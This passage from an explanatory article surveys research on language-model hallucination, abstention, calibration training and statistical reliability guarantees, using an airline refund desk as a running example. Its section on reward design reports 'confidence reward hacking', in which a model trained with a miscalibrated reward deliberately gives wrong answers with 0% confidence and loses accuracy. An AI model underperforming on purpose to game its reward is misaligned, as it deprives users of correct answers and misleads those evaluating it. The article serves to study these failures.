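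Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them belong to species caught only once. Then the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be missing from the text. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, mainly those it never saw.

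The exact bound subtracts corrections that shrink as the number of training examples grows. By its formula, they come to about 12 percentage points for a million examples and about 1 point for a billion, so 20% becomes roughly 19% in the larger case. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also constructs a learner that comes close to the bound. It memorizes every fact it has seen. For facts it hasn't seen, it writes "I don't know" as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

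That learner shows why adding training text in which people admit ignorance wouldn't solve the problem. A next-word predictor would learn from it how often writers say they don't know, which has little to do with what the model itself knows.

Facts seen once don't account for every error. Researchers mention published articles in many places, yet language models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such titles. They give a clearer case from the 1980s and 1990s, when leading language models predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" to predict whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If sentences with "her" and "his" are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

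### Next-word calibration and stated confidence

The result about birthdays applies to models with a small δ, which Kalai and colleagues describe as a weak form of calibration. This form of calibration concerns the probabilities a model uses to choose its next words. The 92% in the refund example is instead a claim about whether the answer is right.

A pretrained model with no information about a person's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets about 0.27% and is right about 0.27% of the time, so the next-word probabilities are calibrated. But the software running the model picks one date and prints it without its probability. If the model instead wrote "March 4, confidence 0.3%", its stated confidence would be calibrated too, and the reader would know to ignore the date.

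Later training can also teach the model to write "I don't know". This prevents the error but makes next-word calibration worse, because the training text usually has a date at that point. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-trained chatbot to be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text, so their theorem is no obstacle to calibrating the confidence it states.

A model's word probabilities can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right if it reasons in writing before it answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, using the average probability of the words in its final answer as its confidence. The paper measured miscalibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bands by confidence and averages the gap between the confidence and the share of right answers in each band. The error was 0.36, where zero is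 perfect. The model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so it gave the words of its final answer probabilities close to 1 whether or not the answer was right.

### How accuracy scores reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further to be helpful and accurate, which considerably reduces false statements. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

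Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations used by popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, the grading guide gives unhelpful replies 3 or 4 out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors or invented details gets 5 or 6.

OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show this effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but its selective risk, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, is 79%, compared with 57% for GPT-5-mini.

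When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and overtook o4-mini in accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%. It answered an additional 62% of the questions but gained only 6 points of accuracy, so roughly 10% of the answers it had withheld would have been right, compared with 43% of those it had originally given. GPT-5-mini had therefore chosen well when to abstain, but abstaining lowered its usual score.

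OpenAI argues that adding a few tests for uncertainty won't be enough while the main leaderboards reward lucky guesses, because developers choose models and training methods by their scores. Training often uses the same scoring, with a program that rewards right answers and treats everything else as a failure.

### What a penalty for errors does

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

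p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50%, 3 above 75%, and 9 above 90%. For the airline's threshold of 95%, the penalty is 19. This is Chow's rule again, with losses measured relative to the score for a right answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, as a teacher would before an exam. To see what difference this makes, they gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models in February 2026, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and otherwise abstains.

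The table shows average scores per question. In each cell, the first number is the score without the consistency check and the second is the score with it.

| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
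| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column, but it also prevented many errors. When the scoring isn't stated, the first two columns are based on the same answers, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to about 9% and lowered accuracy by 10 points. For GPT-5, it reduced wrong answers from about 44% to about 14% and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

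When the model is told the scoring, the check improves every score, even with no penalty for errors. The no-penalty comparison gives the check a slight advantage, because the researchers changed the procedure for that case. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalised, so they had the model choose the better of its two answers. The results with a penalty are more informative. With a penalty of 1, the results favour the check whether or not the model is told about the penalty, and stating the penalty also raised the scores of all four models without the check.

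Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in all cases but one, but they didn't abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers given were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, it means that fewer than nine in ten were right.

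The researchers tested four models from 2025 with default settings, so the table isn't a fair ranking of them. They also acknowledge that chatbot users rarely state a threshold. An airline could automatically add one to every customer's message, but the experiment suggests that the instruction alone would not produce the requested accuracy.

### Training with a fixed penalty

Developers can build the penalty into training. The experiments below use reinforcement learning, mostly a version called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each training question, a program scores them, and training makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. All the models are openly available and have at most about 30 billion parameters, so they are much smaller than the leading commercial models.

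*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of scoring. The first gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, all the scores are equal, so the model doesn't learn to prefer one to the other. If the group also contains a right answer, the training discourages abstention as much as error. The second way gives an abstention 0, which ranks it above a wrong answer and below a right one.

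They also tested R-Tuning, an older method that uses no rewards. They sampled 256 responses to each training question. If none was right, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know", and then trained the model to imitate the reference answers. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B answering factual questions from the CRAG dataset with retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
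|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reward without credit for abstaining | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward with abstention at 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the first reward, the second lowered accuracy by 3.7 points but halved the errors. Its selective risk was still 26%, far too high for refunds. A penalty of 1 only requires the model to be right more often than wrong, and the trained model fell short of that on harder questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require linking several facts, it got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong.

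A stricter application needs a larger penalty. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li suggest setting the error penalty λ to 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. A penalty of 100 corresponds to a threshold of about 99%. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each penalty, so a developer who later wants a different threshold has to train again or switch models.

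A fixed reward is also the same for every abstention, including those on questions the model could usually answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, adjust the reward for abstaining according to the model's other responses to the same question. Suppose a model responds to a question eight times and abstains once. Under their default settings, the reward for abstaining is about +0.46 if six of the seven answers are wrong and about −0.46 if six are right. They also penalize wrong answers more when the model gave their words a high probability. Across two models and three sets of questions, this reduced the mean calibration error by 30.8%. Confidence here is the average probability of the words, which isn't shown to users of the trained model. They still see only an answer or "I don't know".

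### Rewarding an accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues train a model to report a number. It writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives the reward

correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

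p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The squared difference reduces the reward unless q = p, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% earns 0.49 on average, and reporting 100% earns 0.40. An answer with a 20% chance earns only 0.04 on average, even with an accurate report.

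This reward is closely related to the penalties for errors. Suppose the model faces the same question at every threshold from 0 to 100% and answers wherever the threshold is below its stated confidence. At threshold t, it earns 1 − t for a right answer and loses t for a wrong one, so answering is worthwhile exactly when p, its probability of being right, is above t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging these scores over all thresholds and doubling the result gives the RLCR reward.

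Small changes to the formula can teach the model to answer wrongly on purpose. Without the first term, the model would earn the most by being certain whether its answer is right, and the easiest way to be certain is to give a wrong answer deliberately and report 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026). If the reward keeps the first term but doubles the squared one, a model that accurately reports its chance p of being right earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by not trying on any question it would probably get wrong.

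They found this behaviour in practice. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, on a version of HotpotQA from which they removed some of the source passages.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR reward with the squared term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

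With the doubled term, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. In the last stage of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled term reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely reduced it on another. The model therefore doesn't always respond to the incentive, but a developer can't assume that it won't.

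Damani and colleagues tested RLCR with a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions, including versions with some of the relevant passages removed. A model trained only for correctness had an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1% and calibration error was 0.03. The confidence scores also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer and a wrong one were picked at random, the right one had the higher confidence 69% of the time with RLCR, compared with 50%, no better than chance, for the other model.

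Calibration carried over only partly to new material. On six sets of questions unlike the training data, including school mathematics and obscure facts, stated confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. That is a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the original model and 0.46 for the model trained only for correctness. A second model trained just to judge the first one's answers had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the new material, so this approach had much the same weakness and also required running two models.

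An airline that used such a model would need to test the model's confidence on real refund questions before choosing a threshold. The confidence scale might also be too coarse. He and colleagues trained their own RLCR model and found that it reported confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, although the prompt didn't require this. With that model, thresholds of 91% and 99% would have the same effect.

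### Training for a threshold stated in the prompt

The most flexible arrangement would be a single model that takes a confidence threshold with each question and abstains when its confidence is lower. An airline could then require 95% for refunds and 70% for restaurant tips. Wu and colleagues tried to train such a model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They drew a random threshold t for each training question, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t). This didn't work, because the trained model's refusal and error rates stayed about the same whatever threshold the prompt gave.

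In October 2026, He and colleagues traced the failure to a routine step in GRPO. After subtracting the group's average score from each response's score, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose four of eight responses are right and four are wrong. At a threshold of 50%, right answers score 1 and wrong ones −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted scores are +1 and −1. At a threshold of 90%, wrong answers score −9. The average is now −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the division cancels the larger penalty and the adjusted scores are again +1 and −1.

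The same thing happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. A group preserves some of the difference only if it contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

He and colleagues removed the division, but then a few questions with high thresholds could dominate the training and make it unstable, because the penalty is 9 at a threshold of 90% and 99 at 99%. They therefore shrank all the scores at high thresholds, gently at first and more strongly as training went on. By the end, a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t. This shrinking doesn't change the best decision, because it multiplies every score at a given threshold by the same factor. The gradual schedule mattered. When the scores were fully shrunk from the start, the model again failed to distinguish the thresholds, and when they weren't shrunk at all,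 its rate of abstention swung sharply.

The method is called RLEC. With a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the accuracy threshold stated in the instruction from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% of questions, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

A 30-billion-parameter model came closer. He and colleagues measured how far its accuracy fell below the stated threshold and averaged the shortfall over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%. With all the questions pooled, the average shortfall was 0.1 percentage points for RLEC and 2.5 for RLCR with a cutoff applied to its confidence. With each benchmark weighted equally, which kept the large and fairly easy ones from dominating, the shortfall was 8.3 points for RLEC and 9.2 for RLCR. The two methods make about the same number of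 errors when they answer the same share of questions, but RLEC can abstain on more questions when the user asks for high reliability.

RLEC did best where the model could often tell whether it had solved the problem. On AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy generally met or exceeded the threshold. Its behaviour changed smoothly as the researchers raised the threshold one percentage point at a time up to 95%, although they had trained it only on thresholds up to 90%.

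On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised set of obscure factual questions, the larger model got only 8.3% right when it had to answer everything. At higher thresholds it abstained much more, but its remaining answers were hardly more reliable. The average shortfall was 36.8 points, which implies that only about 9% of those answers were right. As He and colleagues point out, errors on such questions often reflect missing knowledge, so the model has less information for telling the questions it can answer from those it can't. These questions are much like the ones about birthdays that never appeared in the training text.

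## Can statistics turn a model's confidence into a guarantee?

A model trained to report its confidence can still be badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions. An airline can check the reported confidence by testing the model on refund questions that clerks have already answered. It can then use the results to choose a confidence threshold, above which the model answers, that very probably keeps selective risk (the share of given answers that are wrong) under a limit.

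The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses a score only to rank answers from more to less reliable. If the model is overconfident, its mistakes on the test questions will show it. A score that ranks answers badly lowers coverage but doesn't make the guarantee false.

### Setting a threshold for the refund desk

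Suppose the airline wants at most 2% of the answers it gives to be wrong, and accepts a 5% chance of choosing a threshold that breaks this limit. It takes 1,000 past questions that were not used to train the model. The model answers each one and reports its confidence, and clerks mark the answers right or wrong. Before seeing the results, the airline writes down five candidate thresholds. The counts here are invented.

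| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Upper bound, corrected for five thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 0 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 97% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 800 | 8 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 80% | 900 | 17 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 3.2% |

The observed error rate is below 2% in every row, but a model with a higher true rate could make only 17 errors in 900 answers by chance. Dong and Shinnou therefore compute a standard upper bound, the Clopper–Pearson bound, for each threshold. If the true error rate were above the bound, a sample would have so few errors less than 5% of the time. The bound for the 80% threshold is 2.8%, so that threshold fails.

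The 90% threshold has a bound of 1.8% and seems to pass. However, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so with five thresholds, the chance that at least one bound is too low can exceed 5%. The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the thresholds, so that each bound has at most a 1% chance of being too low and the chance that any of them is too low stays within 5%. This correction raises the bounds. Of the thresholds that still pass, the airline keeps the 95% threshold because it lets the system answer the most questions, 60% of them.

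Another method loses less coverage. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) test thresholds in order from strictest to most permissive and stop at the first failure. The procedure can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes the test, so the 5% doesn't have to be divided among the thresholds. At the refund desk, this method would accept the 90% threshold and answer 80% of the questions. The starting threshold must be sensible, however. If only 50 answers met it, the bound would be 5.8% even with no errors, so the first test would fail and the system would have to abstain on every question.

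Some researchers skip both safeguards. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with the 5% divided, but drop the division in their experiments. They justify this by citing the fixed-order method, yet their printed algorithm continues testing after a failure and keeps the largest threshold that passes. Neither proof covers that procedure. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact case in which a related rule, also based on keeping the most permissive threshold that looks safe, exceeds its limit. The error rate can rise and fall as the threshold loosens, so a lucky run of right answers can make an unsafe threshold look safe.

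Salem and colleagues chose among 100 thresholds without dividing the error budget among them. On school science questions from the same pool as the calibration questions, one model exceeded its 10% limit in 11% of trials, although the method was supposed to allow this in only 5%. The researchers blame the small calibration set of about 586 questions. The undivided error budget and chance variation in the test questions may also have contributed.

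In Dong and Shinnou's tests, the average error rate nevertheless stayed below the limit in nearly every case. Llama 3.1 8B got 11.5% of general-knowledge questions wrong when it answered all of them. With a 5% limit, it answered 72% of the questions and got 4.2% of those wrong. With a 10% limit, it answered 94% and got 9.0% wrong.

Vicuna 13B, an older model, was an exception. On commonsense questions with a 5% limit on the error rate, the procedure found a threshold in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. When thresholds rarely pass, those that do often pass because the sample happened to contain few errors. The guarantee covers every run of the procedure, including those that find no threshold, so it doesn't hold for a developer who keeps drawing new samples until one passes.

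In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin applied a corrected bound to judging passages that language models had quoted from the Qur'an and Hadith, a task where mistakes can give serious offence. Their system combined the outputs of seven model runs and abstained when too many disagreed. It abstained on 44% of the passages and judged 94% of the rest correctly.

### How many answers a guarantee needs

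If a system's true error rate is 1%, the chance that it gets 299 answers in a row right is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. About 300 accepted answers without an error therefore support an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, n answers without an error support a limit of about 3/n, so a limit of 0.01%, or one wrong answer in 10,000, requires about 30,000 answers without an error.

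| Errors found | Accepted answers for a 1% limit | For 0.1% | For 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 4 | 910 | 9,200 | 92,000 |

These figures assume the airline fixes a single threshold in advance. If it divides the 5% among five thresholds, it needs about 460 answers without an error to support a 1% limit.

Only accepted answers count, so a system with 40% coverage needs 75,000 questions to produce 30,000 of them. If clerks take two minutes to mark each accepted answer, marking them all takes 1,000 hours. The clerks' error rate also has to be lower than the error limit. Clerks who wrongly reject one good answer in 1,000 would record about 30 errors even for a perfect system, and clerks who overlook bad answers would make the bound too low. The calculation also treats the answers as independent, but the airline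 learns little more from 300 messages about the same cancelled flight than from one.

The choice of formula matters a lot. Dong and Shinnou also tried the Hoeffding bound, which is easier to compute but doesn't get tighter when errors are rare. Supporting a 1% limit with it would take about 15,000 answers without an error, compared with 300 for the Clopper–Pearson bound. On the general-knowledge questions with a 5% limit, the Hoeffding bound never gave a threshold for six of the seven models, while the Clopper–Pearson bound always gave one for four of the seven.

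The limit also applies only to what the marking counts as an error. For the general-knowledge questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if a program scored its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or higher. Their strictest error limit was 5%, so these experiments don't show how much coverage would remain at the 1% or 0.01% that an airline or a hospital might want.

### Removing doubtful claims from a long answer

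*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a method that deletes the doubtful claims from an answer and keeps the rest, so a biography with 20 claims need not be withheld entirely because of one doubtful date. The method adapts conformal prediction, a general technique for turning a model's scores into guarantees by comparing a new case with past ones.

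In their version, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims. It then writes five more answers to the same question, and each claim's score is the number of those answers that contain it. People mark every claim true or false in the answers to a set of calibration questions. The cutoff for each calibration answer is the lowest score threshold that would have removed all its false claims.

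Suppose there are 50 calibration answers and the target is that 80% of new answers contain no false claim. The method sorts the 50 cutoffs and uses the 41st lowest as the threshold for new answers. If the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same source in no special order, the new answer's cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 positions in the combined list. The threshold removes all of the new answer's false claims if that cutoff falls in the first 41 positions, which has a probability of 41/51, or just over 80%. This holds even if the scores are poor.

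This method can reach a 99% target with 99 calibration questions, compared with the 299 error-free answers in the earlier calculation, because its guarantee is weaker. The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, and the one set the developer has may give a rate below 99%. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing. The results were close to the target on average but varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because the test sets were so small.

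Wang and colleagues point out another weakness of averaged guarantees, which appears when a system answers few questions. The excess in selective risk equals the excess in the error rate across all questions divided by coverage, so a small excess can become a large one. If the system answers only 5% of the questions, an excess of 0.1 percentage points becomes 2 points.

Claim filtering raised the share of GPT-4's biographies with no false claims from less than a third to about 80%, and kept around half of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, filtering removed his date of birth and a sentence about award nominations, but kept the claims about his newspaper, books and teaching. For mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the steps raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

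The method sometimes removes every claim, and it counts the resulting empty answer as correct because it contains no false claim. If a system meets a 90% target but half its answers are empty, up to 20% of the others may contain a falsehood. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models that answer from reference documents and found that high targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. They propose reporting how many answers are empty, how accurate the others are, and whether those others still answer the question.

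Deleting a claim is especially harmful when other claims depend on it, as when a calculation loses a step. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a refinement that preserves the logical structure of an argument, but notes that this requires knowing which claims depend on which. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes making doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them, for example by replacing an exact date with a decade.

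In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) select among complete answers instead of editing them. They score each claim in an answer assuming the earlier ones are true, multiply the scores, and keep only answers whose product is above a calibrated threshold. The system can also abstain, which again counts as correct. On biographies and mathematics problems, this method met the same targets as filtering and gave more useful answers.

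### Why a 1% limit may not hold for every group

A limit on selective risk applies to all the accepted answers together. In the refund example, the 95% threshold lets through 600 answers, of which 3 are wrong. If all 3 concern passengers denied boarding, and the system answered only 30 such questions, then 10% of the answers to those passengers were wrong, even though the overall error rate is 0.5%.

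Ideally, the airline would have a guarantee for each question. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) cites a 2021 proof by Barber and colleagues that no method can guarantee this exactly without assumptions about the data. Guarantees for groups that the airline defines in advance are possible, but they need more data. Salem and colleagues give each group its own threshold and divide the permitted chance of failure among the groups. If the airline did this for 20 groups and limited the error rate to 1% in each, every group would need about 600 accepted answers without an error, or 12,000 in all.

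Salem and colleagues grouped the school science questions by difficulty and tested their method on them with a 10% limit. Coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for one model and from 69.5% to 47.5% for another. Most of their experiments used the same data to set several thresholds that depend on each other, which weakens the proof slightly. A stricter version, which uses separate data for each level of the grouping, lowered coverage by a further 0.6 to 5.5 points.

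Group guarantees hold even if the share of questions from each group changes, as long as the system can tell which group a question belongs to and new questions within a group resemble the old ones. For example, a refund desk's guarantee for questions about cancelled flights would still hold if cancellations became more common, but might not if a new kind of cancellation appeared that the model handled badly.

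Other methods let the threshold vary with the question. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes how Cherian and colleagues extended claim filtering to provide guarantees across subgroups of prompts. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) reports that a threshold based on features of the question made answers more reliable within subgroups than a single threshold did.

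### When the model's scores change after calibration

Exchangeability has to hold for the scores as well as the questions, because the same question can get a different score if the model, its settings or the surrounding conversation changes. Researchers tested all three kinds of change in 2026.

Chen and colleagues set thresholds for a smaller model's answers using claims that GPT-4 had written and Mohri and Hashimoto had marked. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, especially at high targets and most clearly on mathematics. The obvious fix is to calibrate on the smaller model's own claims, but new claims must then be marked whenever the model changes.

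Replacing some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones also sharply reduced the share of fully correct answers. When a quarter of the test claims were replacements, calibrating on data with the same proportion brought the share back to the target. But many more answers were then empty, because the scores couldn't separate the replacements from true claims. Calibrating on data with only 10% replacements left the share far below the target. The fix therefore depends on the developer knowing roughly how many such falsehoods to expect.

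In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the model and questions the same and changed only how the model ran. They used multiple-choice questions and the original form of conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers with a guarantee that the right one is in the set, say, 90% of the time. Researchers also call this share "coverage", so this section calls it the "inclusion rate" to avoid confusion. One setting they changed was temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its top choices. If one option is three times as probable as another at a temperature of 2, it is 81 times as probable at 0.5. A right answer that was a close second can then fall below a threshold set at the higher temperature. They also changed the precision of the model's stored numbers, which operators reduce to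 save memory.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the inclusion rate averaged 90.2% across eight small models when the settings matched. When the thresholds came from other settings, the average was 63.9%, and it fell to 50.8% with the worst choice of settings. Some combinations of model and data were barely affected, and the researchers found no simple rule for predicting which ones.

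Calibrating under every setting and using the most permissive of the resulting thresholds returned the inclusion rate to the target in nearly all cases, but it produced larger, less useful sets of answers. It also requires the operator to list every setting in advance and have marked questions for each. An airline that rents a model from another company may not know when the settings change.

Hu and Su studied models that see other agents' answers before giving their own. They set the thresholds while each model worked alone, targeting a 90% inclusion rate. On the same questions, the rate fell to 74% when the other agents unanimously gave a wrong answer. Many models had shifted their probability from the right answer to that wrong one.

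When conditions change, a standard repair is to give more weight to the calibration questions that resemble the new ones. If storm cancellations rise from 5% of messages to 50%, each past storm question counts ten times as much. This assumes that only the mix of questions has changed and that the developer can estimate by how much. In Hu and Su's experiment the mix was the same, so every question kept its original weight and the repair had no effect. Giving each model its own threshold wasn't enough either, since three of the four models still had inclusion rates between 61% and 74%.

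Calibrating on conversations that contained the same misleading answers restored the 90%. This repair assumes that the developer can predict or recognize the misleading conversations, and a developer who could recognize them could remove them. It also enlarged the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. In the system studied, an agent acts without asking a person only if its set contains a single answer. This happened on 44.6% of questions under normal conditions, but on only 3.6% after the repair.

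Questions can also change in ways no one has seen before. Saeed and colleagues took thresholds with a 10% limit and tested them on new subjects, altered lists of options and other unfamiliar conditions. Their best method exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, even though they included two kinds of unfamiliar data in the calibration. A more common confidence score, the probability of the top answer, exceeded it in 5 to 15 tests. They state that no guarantee is possible for unseen changes.

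Monitoring can detect changes. One of their tests compares how often the model gives each answer with how often it did before, and it detected 95–99% of changes in the frequency of the right answers. After an alarm, their system switches to a more cautious threshold, which has no proven limit on the error rate under the new conditions. To regain a 1% limit during a winter storm, the airline's clerks would have to check about 300 accepted answers to storm questions and find no errors.

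## How much coverage does each approach give up for reliability?

When an airline raises its confidence threshold, fewer wrong answers reach customers, but clerks have to handle more questions. A verified component also gives up coverage for reliability, because it confirms only what it can prove. Few experiments have tested both kinds of system on the same material. In one, Amazon's researchers compared ARc, their solver-based policy checker, with general models that judged the same answers without a solver. *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification* gives the counts of right and wrong approvals, from which coverage and selective risk can be calculated.

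### ARc and the judges on 1,689 decisions

The researchers started from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They took 377 correct answers and made 172 faulty ones mechanically, by dropping a condition, reversing the answer or merging two contradictory answers. Another 14 questions had no answer in the document. Each system went through all 563 items three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. A perfect checker would have approved 67% of them.

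ARc used rules that it had extracted automatically and no person had reviewed. It was mainly compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, which read the document, the question and the answer and gave a verdict directly. The table calls this model the judge and also includes two academic methods. LINC translates text into first-order logic for a theorem prover and takes a vote over several translations. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers a model gives to the same question.

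| System | Approved | Wrongly approved | Coverage | Selective risk | Right answers approved | Measured soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 76 | 1 | 4.5% | 1.3% | 6.6% | 99.9% |
| ARc, three translations agree | 179 | 10 | 10.6% | 5.6% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 205 | 14 | 12.1% | 6.8% | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| ARc, one translation | 344 | 27 | 20.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
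| Judge, three runs agree | 396 | 30 | 23.4% | 7.6% | 32.4% | 98.2% |
| Judge, one run | 435 | 35 | 25.8% | 8.0% | 35.4% | 97.9% |
| Judge, extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 39.7% | 7.3% | 55.0% | 97.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 1,094 | 118 | 64.8% | 10.8% | 86.3% | 93.0% |
| Approving everything | 1,689 | 558 | 100% | 33.0% | 100% | 67.0% |

ARc approved about one right answer in seven at its strictest setting. The judge approved more than half of the right answers when it could reason at length first. Requiring three translations to agree, instead of relying on one, removed 17 of ARc's wrong approvals and 148 of its right ones, or about nine right approvals for each wrong one.

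ARc's caution probably comes partly from its extracted rules, not only from its solver. In a separate run, three judges read those rules in place of the document. They approved 277 answers, down from 330, and the share of wrong approvals fell from 7.9% to 6.5%, which is close to ARc's own figure even though the judges used no solver.

### What 99.4% soundness measures

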